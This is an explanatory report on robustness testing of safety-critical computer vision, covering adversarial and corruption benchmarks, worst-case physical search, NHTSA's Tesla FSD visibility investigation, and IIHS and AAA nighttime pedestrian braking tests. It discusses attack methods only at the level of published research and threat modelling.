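# Robustness testing of safety-critical computer vision: which perturbations matter in real deployment

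## What does it mean to test a vision system for robustness?

Computer vision systems extract information from images, such as where the pedestrians are in a street scene, whether a scan shows a tumour, or how far an aircraft is from the runway. Most now rely on neural networks, programs with millions of numerical weights that engineers adjust by training on labelled examples. Robustness testing measures whether a system keeps giving right answers when the image changes in ways that should not affect the answer. These changes may come from low sun, a dirty lens, or someone deliberately editing the image. When the output brakes a car or guides a diagnosis, a wrong answer can injure someone, and high accuracy on clean test photographs is weak evidence that the system is safe.

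### From the camera to the brakes

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a simple example. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes AEB as a system that uses sensors to detect when a car is close to hitting a vehicle or pedestrian in front, and then applies the brakes. A rule that NHTSA finalised in 2024 requires AEB to be standard on passenger cars and other vehicles of up to 4,536 kilograms by September 2029.

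Most manufacturers combine at least two sensors, such as a camera and a radar. Mobileye, a supplier of driver assistance systems, says it can satisfy the US rule with one front-facing camera, according to SAE Media's *Mobileye Ready to Meet FMVSS 127 with Vision-Only System*. The need for a vision test is clearest in a camera-only design, because no second sensor can make up for a bad image.

In such a car, light passes through the windscreen and the lens onto a sensor, which records a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A neural network takes this grid as input. A classifier assigns one label to the whole image, such as "car" or "no car", while a detector also marks where each object is. Further software turns the detections into what *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) calls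 a world model, typically a list with one entry for each road user. The planning software uses that list and the car's own speed to estimate the time left before a collision and determine whether to brake. Braking changes what the camera records next.

A vision system can introduce errors into the world model by missing a pedestrian (a false negative), reporting an object where the road is empty (a false positive), underestimating a road user's speed, or mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist. In automatic emergency braking (AEB), a false negative can cause a collision, and a false positive can cause a hard stop in moving traffic. A test that counts only misses would ignore these unnecessary stops and favour systems that brake too readily.

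### Perturbations, families and severity

A perturbation is a change to the scene, the camera or the image that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Perturbations with one cause and adjustable parameters form a perturbation family. Fog of varying density is one family, and motion blur of varying length is another. Severity is the strength of a perturbation within its family, measured in physical units where possible. "Visibility of 50 metres" is a better description than "fog level 4" because another laboratory can reproduce it and an engineer can look up how often it occurs.

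A changed output is an error when the correct answer has not changed. If someone repaints a speed limit sign from 30 to 80, a classifier that now outputs 80 is right. If snow falls on the sign, the limit is still 30 and any other output is wrong. The case is even clearer for very small changes. Digital images often store each colour value in 8 bits, which discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a classifier therefore has no good reason to respond differently to two images that differ by less than that.

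Fog can become so thick that the image holds no trace of a pedestrian on the road. The correct answer is still that a pedestrian is there, but no program could recover it from that image. Beyond this point, a tester can fairly require only degradation detection, which means the system detects that the camera's view is no longer good enough and warns the driver or limits what it does.

### The worst change to the pixels

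Families and severities define what a tester may change. The tester must also decide how to score the results, and researchers have settled on three main objectives. The best known grew out of a 2013 paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed that they could make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly by computing a change too small for a person to notice. They called such inputs adversarial examples. Networks with a different design or different training data often misclassified the same altered image, which suggested that the weakness was not limited to one badly trained model.

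Researchers were studying attacks on machine learning before they turned to deep networks. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, cites a 2007 workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments and includes the criticism that later researchers rediscovered phenomena already well known there. But the work on deep networks made the subject large, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still credits Szegedy and colleagues with the first empirical observation of adversarial perturbations.

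Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the problem into what became its standard form. For a fixed model, the quantity to measure is

$$R_{\text{pixel}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

The image $x$ is a long list of pixel values, and $y$ is its correct label. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution the test images come from, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. The perturbation $\delta$ contains one number for every pixel value, $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the size of the largest of those numbers, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on that size. The "max" picks the most damaging permitted change for each image separately, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages the resulting loss over images.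 Mądry and colleagues used the formula for training, by searching for weights that make $R_{\text{pixel}}$ small, whereas a tester keeps the weights fixed and measures $R_{\text{pixel}}$.

A common limit is $\varepsilon=8/255$. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit lets each value move up or down by at most eight steps, or about 3% of the brightness range. A value of 120, for example, may end anywhere from 112 to 128. Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph's pixel values by only about one step, and this changed how GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, classified it.

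Finding the maximum loss requires a search. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method uses the gradient of the loss to determine whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, then changes every value by $\varepsilon$ in that direction. Projected gradient descent repeats this process in smaller steps and brings the image back within the limit after each one. Neither method is certain to find the true maximum, so a model that withstands them may still fail against a stronger attack. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses were close together, without extreme outliers, which gives some reassurance that the search isn't missing much higher losses.

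Random noise is no substitute for a computed attack of the same size, because a model's average case can be much milder than its worst case. Consider a simple model that multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, an attacker can shift the total by $\varepsilon mn$ by raising each value by $\varepsilon$ where its weight is positive and lowering it by $\varepsilon$ where its weight is negative. Random changes mostly cancel, so if the weights are all of equal magnitude, noise of plus or minus $\varepsilon$ typically shifts the total by only about $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$. The attack's shift is therefore about $\sqrt{n}$ times as large, which is about 1,340 times for this toy model on a 1000 by 600 colour image with 1.8 million values.

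Real networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment on handwritten digits. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training on such examples cut the figure to 17.9%. Training on random noise with the same limit left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Thousands of random trials can therefore miss a failure that a directed search finds in one step. Researchers disagree about whether a failure that only a directed search can find matters for a car on the road.

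### The average over common corruptions

Blur, sensor noise and fog do not aim at a model's weak points, and an average suits them better. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, defined corruption robustness in this way and set it beside the adversarial kind. In terms of loss, their objective is

$$R_{\text{average}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[L(\theta,\,c(x),\,y)\right]$$

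where $c$ is a corruption, such as blur of a certain strength, $c(x)$ is the corrupted image, and $C$ is the set of corruptions, ideally weighted by how often each occurs in the world. The other symbols keep their meaning. If $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the result is simply the error rate on corrupted images. There is no "max" in the formula, because nobody tailors $c$ to the model.

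The ImageNet-C benchmark uses software to apply 15 types of corruption, at five severities each, to a standard set of photographs. How well these effects match real conditions is a separate question. Averaging the results can also hide a serious failure. Suppose a detector is right 99% of the time under 74 of the 75 combinations of type and severity, and never under the last. Its average accuracy is still 97.7%. If the last combination is severe frost on the lens, the average hides the result that the maker of a braking system most needs. ImageNet-C's summary score also gives each corruption type equal weight, while a particular road may have fog on a few days a year and darkness every night.

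### The worst physical conditions

The remaining objective keeps the worst case but searches over quantities that exist in the world, such as the angle of the sun. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, replaced the added pixel change with a function that produces the altered image:

$$R_{\text{physical}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\varphi\in\Phi}L(\theta,\,G(x,\varphi),\,y)\right]$$

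The symbol $\varphi$ is one or more physical parameters, such as the sun's height above the horizon and its bearing relative to the car. $\Phi$ is the range of values that the tester allows, and $G(x,\varphi)$ is the image $x$ as it would look under those conditions. (Robey and colleagues write $\delta$ and $\Delta$ for $\varphi$ and $\Phi$.) The pixel objective is the special case in which $\varphi$ is a bounded list of pixel changes and $G$ adds them to the image.

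A pixel attack on a 1000 by 600 image must set 1.8 million numbers, while a search over the sun's position sets only its height and bearing. A tester could step through the height every 5 degrees and the bearing every 10 degrees with 684 images per scene, though a narrow failure might still lie between the steps. Changes in lighting can also alter pixels far more than a pixel attack does. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) object in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* that limits on pixel changes do not correspond to the way light forms an image. They built a renderer, a program that computes an image from a description of a scene, and made it also calculate how each pixel responds to a change in the lighting. They then followed the gradient back through the classifier and the renderer to find lighting under which the classifier mistook a T-shirt for a miniskirt. Some of their altered images still looked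 natural when the largest pixel change was about 0.82 of the range, although arbitrary pixel changes of that size wreck an image.

$G$ can be hard to specify. Rotating an image has an exact formula, but no equation turns a photograph of a sunny street into the same street in snow. Robey and colleagues trained neural networks to generate such images from unlabelled examples. A worst case found this way may be unrealistic, because the search can exploit a flaw in the generator that no real camera would record. Suitable tools have also been scarce. *RenderBender* (2024), a survey of attacks that use renderers of this kind, cites only two works that manipulate a scene's lighting and describes the area as underexplored.

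The range $\Phi$ should come from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the system was designed for, including roads, weather and time of day. An AEB system meant for night driving needs tests in the dark. If the ODD excludes heavy snow, missing a pedestrian in a blizzard is not a failure within the domain, but the tester should check whether the system detected that it had left the domain. According to Hoss and colleagues, the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping includes lighting and weather among the parameters of its collision-avoidance tests, and requires the car to detect conditions that shorten its field of view.

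### Malicious and natural causes

The cause of a perturbation and the way a tester searches for it are separate choices, so worst-case tests can be used for natural conditions as well as for attacks. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, divides the subject into adversarial robustness and natural robustness, which encourages readers to assume that worst-case tests are for attackers and averages are for weather. But a search for the most harmful sun angle is also useful, because a large fleet of cars will sooner or later meet nearly every sun angle within its operational design domain (ODD).

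The cause of a failure matters when a tester estimates its risk, which depends partly on how often that cause occurs. Weather records show how often fog occurs, but no such record exists for attackers, whose behaviour depends on motive, access and cost, and who may repeat an attack that works. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) found that natural image changes had received disproportionately little study, although they reduced performance about as much as adversarial ones.

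Natural causes also fit badly into traditional safety engineering, which looks for broken parts. A camera facing a low sun may be working perfectly. The international standard ISO 21448 covers such hazards and calls for manufacturers to identify triggering conditions, such as poor weather or bad reflections, that set off hazardous behaviour in a system with no broken part.

### Testing the model and testing the car

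All three formulas score a model's output. A component-level test does the same by running the vision model alone, usually on stored images, and counting its errors. This is cheap, and engineers can repeat it exactly on every new software version. A system-level test runs the whole product, including tracking, planning and control, and measures its behavior. For AEB, the measure might be the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian, or the speed at impact.

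Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) show in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* that a misclassified image does not always lead to a crash. They simulated an automatic emergency braking system in which radar measured distances up to 30 metres and a camera with an image classifier covered the road beyond. They varied the brightness of the picture, the distance of a stationary car ahead and its position across the road. The classifier, AlexNet, failed to recognise the car in some dark pictures where it stood in the middle of the road. Such a failure led to a collision when the approaching vehicle started 40 metres away at 25 miles per hour, but the vehicle avoided the crash despite a misclassification when it started 45 metres away at the same speed.

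A second classifier, Inception-v3, made fewer errors, but the search found an isolated one with the car less than 5 metres away. At that range the system relied on radar, so the error did not affect its behaviour. A component-level test would have counted all these errors as the same kind.

A tester can also run the worst-case search on the whole system, scoring each trial by the vehicle's behaviour instead of the model's loss. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) did this for emergency braking in the CARLA driving simulator. The search varied the starting positions of the car and a pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed and acceleration, and the weather, and it did not require access to the braking system's internal design. However, each trial requires a full simulated drive, so a tester can run far fewer trials than with single images.

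## Which conditions have defeated vision systems on roads and test tracks?

Simulated drives can show how a vision error might cause a crash, but their results depend on how accurate the simulator is. Crashes on public roads and trials on test tracks involve real light and production cars. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has been investigating Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust, and two American organisations have tested how well automatic emergency braking (AEB) protects pedestrians at night.

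### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a camera-only driver assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. In October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, after Tesla reported four crashes in which a car had entered an area of poor visibility with FSD engaged. NHTSA's opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists sun glare, fog and airborne dust as examples. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. The fatal crash involved a 2021 Model Y in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023, according to CBS News.

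On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which could give it grounds to seek a recall, TTNews reported. The number of crashes had grown to nine, still with one death, and the number of vehicles under investigation had risen from 2.4 million to about 3.2 million. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the engineering analysis, adds six more recent incidents that might be related.

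In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD did not detect the conditions impairing its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The defect NHTSA alleges is a failure to detect when the cameras are impaired, so a system could lose sight of a car in thick fog without having this defect if it warned the driver in time.

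At 65 miles per hour (mph), a car covers 29 metres every second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car travels 44 metres before braking begins and another 60 metres before it stops. If the alert comes when a stationary vehicle is 50 metres ahead, the car will still be doing about 61 mph when it hits.

Tesla built its degradation detection system when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone, in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it filed its report on the Arizona death. Tesla later estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though not necessarily prevented them. NHTSA closed the preliminary stage in a companion summary of *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), still not knowing when Tesla had deployed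 the update or which cars had it.

NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests on 2 July 2026, in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect an object, and the greatest at which it can classify one, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Where a condition varies in severity, Tesla must give physical measures such as visibility range or fog density. NHTSA also asked how long FSD takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all.

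Several of NHTSA's requests concern Tesla's design choices. The agency asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime, and how many examples of fog, glare and dust its training data contained. It asks about changes meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they altered the rate of missed detections. The agency also requests the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system.

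Tesla did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked for comment on the March upgrade. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that what it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Even if that is right, the claim does not cover fog or dust. In its letter, NHTSA quotes 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", replying to a post that said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

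At Tesla's request, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight answers, including those on photon-counting and the details of each crash, from 12 August to 23 September. The answer on detection distance remained due on 12 August. These steps gather evidence about an alleged defect but do not establish that it exists.

In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths in cars using FSD or Autopilot, an older Tesla driver assistance system. Those crashes should not be added to the visibility count without more information, because a system can be engaged during a crash unrelated to what its cameras recorded.

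### Conditions a car can clear

NHTSA's July letter defines "reduced visibility conditions" in this case as circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear, such as airborne obscurants or light sources that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. The definition may therefore leave out general rain and darkness, which, according to a footnote, a car may clear with its wipers and headlights. Wipers cannot clear fog or dust from the air between the camera and the hazard.

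Glare is harder to classify because the definition includes light sources, but according to the same footnote, exposure compensation, which adjusts how much light the camera records, may deal with light shining into the sensor. Whether glare counts as a condition that a particular car can clear therefore depends on how well its camera and software handle it, which is also at issue in Tesla's photon-counting claim.

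The distinction makes sense for an investigation of missing warnings, since a warning every time night fell would be useless. But darkness can still be dangerous. Headlights do not reliably solve the problem for pedestrian AEB, a separate function from FSD that many manufacturers offer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, has found that pedestrian AEB reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads (*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, 2025). About 77% of US pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened at night, according to preliminary state data in a report by the American Automobile Association (AAA) (*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems*, 2025).

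### Reflective clothing at night

IIHS went on to test whether street lighting and more visible clothing would help. Its researchers drove three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the track at a right angle. The dummy wore one of four outfits:

- a black sweatshirt and trousers
- the same black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints
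- a reflective jacket with black trousers
- a white sweatshirt and trousers

The retroreflective strips were arranged much like those on road workers' clothing, although real workwear is usually bright orange or yellow underneath. Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, so it looks bright to a driver sitting just above the headlights.

The tests covered the crossing with no road lighting, at 10 lux and at 20 lux. Lux measures the light falling on a surface, and US federal guidance recommends 20 lux for a crosswalk. The researchers used low beams for every combination and added a high-beam test for the black outfit on the unlit road. The table gives the average reduction in speed, from 0% if the car never slowed to 100% if it stopped every time.

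| Outfit | Road lighting | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, high beams | None | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Black | None | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black | 10 lux | 9% | 31% | 100% |
| Black | 20 lux | 39% | 84% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | None | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 10 lux | 0% | 58% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 20 lux | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips | None | 0% | 0% | 100% |
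| Reflective strips | 10 lux | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| Reflective strips | 20 lux | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| White | None | 0% | 38% | 100% |
| White | 10 lux | 95% | 33% | 100% |
| White | 20 lux | 62% | 32% | 100% |

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its runs, the Mazda in 88%, and the Subaru only once. The most consistent failure was with the reflective strips, when neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed under any lighting. David Kidd, who wrote the study paper with Watson Spivey, says strips on moving joints help a driver recognise a walking person but "probably confounded" the cars' sensors. IIHS has not established the cause, but the strips still acted as a triggering condition because nothing in either car was broken.

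More light sometimes made the cars slow down less. When the dummy wore white, the Honda shed 95% of its speed at 10 lux but only 62% at 20 lux, so its average remaining speed rose from about 1 mph to nearly 10 mph. The Mazda also slowed slightly less for white clothing as the lighting increased, from 38% to 33% and then 32%. With black clothing, as expected, both cars did much better at 20 lux than on an unlit road.

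Small differences in this table deserve little weight because some of the averages in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) come from very few runs. The Subaru's 82% must come from a single run. IIHS says the car slowed by more than 80% in its only collision, and averaging that run with even one full stop would have given at least 90%. The Mazda's slight decline in white clothing could easily be due to chance. The Honda's drop of 33 percentage points is harder to dismiss, but it also needs to be replicated.

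Lighting also changed which outfit the Mazda slowed for most. On the unlit road, it slowed most for the reflective jacket, then white, then black. At 20 lux, the order was black, the jacket, then white. A tester who varied only the lighting and kept the dummy in black would have concluded that street lights help both cars, and would have missed the Honda's trouble with white clothing at 20 lux and both cars' complete failure with the strips.

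Ratings based on a standard dummy have the same weakness. The dummies in the IIHS test of nighttime pedestrian crash prevention wear black shirts and blue trousers. IIHS had rated the Honda "advanced" in that test, one step below the Subaru's "superior", and had not rated the Mazda.

### Four cars in work clothes

AAA ran a similar test in 2025 with clothing that American road workers and emergency crews commonly wear. The clothing meets a US standard, ANSI Class 3, and combines a fluorescent shirt and trousers with retroreflective material. AAA tested a 2024 Honda Accord and the 2025 Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3, all newer versions of cars it had tested in 2019. It kept the procedure close to the 2019 one, with a dummy crossing ahead of a car travelling at 25 mph.

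In 2019, none of the cars detected the dummy at night. In 2025, the new cars avoided it in 60% of night runs when it wore ordinary clothing. This is real progress, but results differed between models, and the pooled figure doesn't show whether all four systems were mediocre or some were good and others bad. High-visibility clothing did no harm by day, when the cars avoided a collision 95% of the time. At night, its effect ranged from better avoidance to "complete loss of detection", depending on the car, according to AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025).

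So the problem that IIHS found extends beyond black clothes with added strips, but some production systems, including those in AAA's cars and the Subaru, can handle reflective material in the dark. The test conditions were otherwise favourable. The asphalt was flat and dry, and AAA had dealers calibrate the sensors of every car except the Tesla, whose manufacturer said this was unnecessary. A car with a dirty windscreen on a wet road may do worse than these figures suggest.

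Both tests involved few vehicle models. A much larger analysis, *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*, used 5,894 IIHS trials on 212 vehicles from model years 2018 to 2023. It started from the same puzzle, that pedestrian AEB prevents crashes but shows no benefit at night. All the trials used IIHS's standard test, so they don't show how the vehicles respond to unusual clothing.

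### Deliberate attacks

NHTSA does not attribute any of the nine FSD crashes to an attacker. This is weak evidence of how often people attack vehicle cameras, because the investigation covers only crashes in reduced visibility. It would not cover a crash on a clear afternoon in which a car misread a road sign because someone had put a sticker on it. A crash caused by someone shining a bright light into a camera could be included, but it might be reported as glare unless a witness or video revealed the source.

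Federal investigators have documented crashes in glare, fog and dust, and have linked them to a possible defect. Their files contain no confirmed malicious attack on the vision system of a car in use, but they were not designed to find one. Researchers' demonstrations can show whether an attack works, but not whether criminals or vandals have tried it.

### What crash records cannot show

Nine crashes are enough to justify an investigation, but they do not show how dangerous fog is for FSD. For that, an analyst would need a rate:

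$$\text{crash rate in fog}=\frac{\text{crashes in fog}}{\text{miles driven in fog}}$$

Crash counts alone don't show which conditions are riskier, because a fleet may drive far more miles in some conditions than in others. Suppose a fleet has 3 crashes in fog and 30 in 100 million miles of clear weather. If it drove 1 million miles in fog, its crash rate there was ten times the clear-weather rate. If it drove 30 million, the rate in fog was only a third of the clear-weather rate.

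NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage since July 2024, divided by vehicle model and by driving mode, such as FSD or manual driving. These figures would help to compare the modes, but they would not be enough to calculate FSD's crash rate in fog or low sun, because the request does not divide the miles by visibility. They also would not include the times when FSD failed in fog and an alert driver took over in time. People also crash in fog and low sun, so judging FSD fairly would require the crash rate for human drivers in the same conditions.

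The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. Reports can also arrive late. Tesla reported the Arizona death seven months after the crash. In its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter of 10 October, NHTSA told Tesla that it had opened an audit of the company's crash reporting after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Outsiders have even less information because the federal records available to them are redacted, a problem that Hill and Parkinson also raise.

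NHTSA lists no owner complaints among the sources for its investigation EA26002. It learned of all nine crashes from Tesla, mandatory crash reports or the media. NHTSA thinks the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, which could explain the lack of complaints.

Crash records also omit whatever the person writing them did not think to include. After a pedestrian crash at night, lighting is a more obvious detail to record than reflective strips on the victim's sleeves, especially since the strips are supposed to make people safer. If a car like the Honda or the Mazda struck a road worker wearing them, a report that listed only "dark, no street lights" would lead readers to attribute the crash to darkness. IIHS could identify the effect of the strips because it tested the same car with the same dummy, with and without them, a comparison that no collection of crash reports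 offers.

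## What do attacks on individual pixels show about a deployed system?

Laboratories can run controlled comparisons like those of IIHS, using stored images instead of a dummy on a track. Their most standardised test is the norm-bounded attack, which changes pixel values within a fixed limit to make a model err. Public leaderboards rank models by how well they resist it. Researchers disagree about how useful these rankings are to manufacturers whose cameras face fog, glare and possibly vandalism.

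### How a model gets its score

A tester attacks a correctly classified image by running a search such as projected gradient descent within the limit $\varepsilon$, then checks whether the model's label has changed.

Adversarial training runs the same search while the model is learning and teaches it to label the altered images correctly. The search is often much shorter in training than in testing. For example, the four models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained on three-step attacks with $\varepsilon=4/255$ and tested on 100-step attacks.

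Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Weak attacks have often inflated this figure. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported. Some defences disrupt the gradient that an attack uses to find errors but don't remove the errors. One warning sign is higher robust accuracy against an attacker who knows the model's weights than against one who doesn't, since the first attacker could always use the second's method.

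AutoAttack, now the usual test, runs four attacks with no settings to tune. Three use gradients, and the fourth needs only the model's outputs. The RobustBench leaderboard ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's results with those of ordinary models, which robustness papers rarely do. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

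| Test images | Limit $\varepsilon$ | Most robust model, under attack | Same model, unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. On ImageNet, the most robust model misclassifies 21.2% of unaltered photographs, more than twice the 9.0% of the best ordinary model. Some of that gap comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared robust ImageNet models with ordinary ones of the same design, the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate. These figures do not transfer directly to a pedestrian detector, but a manufacturer considering adversarial training should expect to lose some accuracy on ordinary images and should measure how much.

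### Which attackers need an invisible change?

Gilmer and colleagues asked what real attackers gain by keeping their changes small. They sorted attackers by the restrictions they face and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

| What the attacker has to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Keep a given image indistinguishable from the original | None found |
| Keep the content of a given image | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
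| Supply something that seems innocent | Hiding a voice assistant command in a television advertisement |
| Deliver certain content in any form | Sending spam or malware |
| Supply anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers will put up with the lower quality. An invisible change might help some attackers avoid notice for longer, but every attacker in the table could continue if it failed.

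The same is true on the road. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works at every viewing angle and in any light. Wind also knocks signs down, so a self-driving car has to cope with a missing sign anyway. (Attackers can also use stickers, and researchers have tested those on production cars.)

A pixel attack is even harder to justify as a realistic threat to a car. The attacker would have to change the image after the sensor records it and before the network reads it. Anyone with that much access to the car's electronics could replace the whole image, and might be able to interfere with the brakes directly.

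A limit on pixel values also matches human perception poorly. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but changes many pixel values greatly. Conversely, an attacker can make an obvious change that leaves the content clear. Gilmer and colleagues tried this on the strongest defence then known for handwritten digits, an adversarially trained model by Mądry and colleagues that nobody had broken within its pixel limit. They altered only the background around each digit, by any amount, and the model's accuracy fell to 0%. In another test they drew random lines across the image, and half the time they found an error within six tries.

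In the simplest attack, the attacker presents ordinary, unaltered images one after another until the model gets one wrong. By this measure, the most robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's table is easier to attack than the best ordinary model.

### What phishers do

Attacks on website filters are common enough to study, unlike attacks on car cameras. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues examined a commercial detector that uses image classifiers to spot phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of them to find 100 that could be adversarial examples.

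The phishers mostly used simple tricks. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred its logo on 23, and cropped the image on 20. Such tricks, which stop software from reading text in a picture, are decades old.

Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out that some phishers computed gradients. Their sample also favours their conclusion, because it contains only pages that left the detector uncertain and would omit any attack that made the detector confidently wrong. People who attack cars may also behave differently from phishers, who can put up many pages cheaply and need only a few to work.

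Keeping a model's weights private does not reliably protect a car from attack. An attacker needs the weights to compute the model's gradients directly, and most manufacturers keep theirs private, but the driving system openpilot has public source code. Szegedy and colleagues also found that images altered to fool one model often fool others, so an attacker may be able to develop the attack on a substitute model.

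Academic research provides little evidence of what attacks on individual pixels show about deployed systems. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used image data, but only 20% experimented on a real system, meaning the whole product rather than a model built for the study.

### A research problem and a threat model

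Part of the dispute comes from confusing two reasons for studying pixel attacks. One is to understand why a network that classifies photographs so well fails after a change that people can't see. The other is to defend a product, which requires a threat model (a description of who might attack, what they want and what they can do). The research question may be worth answering even if no attacker ever edits a pixel.

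The talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* shows a picture of a cat that a classifier labels as guacamole. Nobody has a reason to carry out this attack, but it exposes a weakness that machine learning models share. In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini asks researchers for new ideas, a real system and a realistic threat model, and gives ad blocking as an example with all three.

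According to Gilmer and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, the pixel limit proposed by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy was meant as a toy problem that would be easy to score, in the hope that its solution would carry over to harder ones. By 2018 the best defences were trained directly against the test, and they did not seem to carry over. A high leaderboard rank is therefore good evidence that a system resists small pixel changes, but a safety case for a car needs separate evidence about anything else.

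### The case for searching for the worst

The critics have shown that attackers are unlikely to use small pixel changes. Their argument is much weaker against worst-case search, which has two strong points in its favour.

Attacks on individual pixels find errors that random testing will miss, as the experiment on handwritten digits by Goodfellow and colleagues showed. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data in which an attacker could reliably find errors in a model that was wrong on fewer than 1 in 100 million random inputs. Goodfellow, dissenting from his co-authors in a section of the same paper, argues that the number of possible errors often matters less than how easy they are to find and repeat. Most undefended models misclassify the images that his fast gradient sign method produces, and an attacker can make such images at will.

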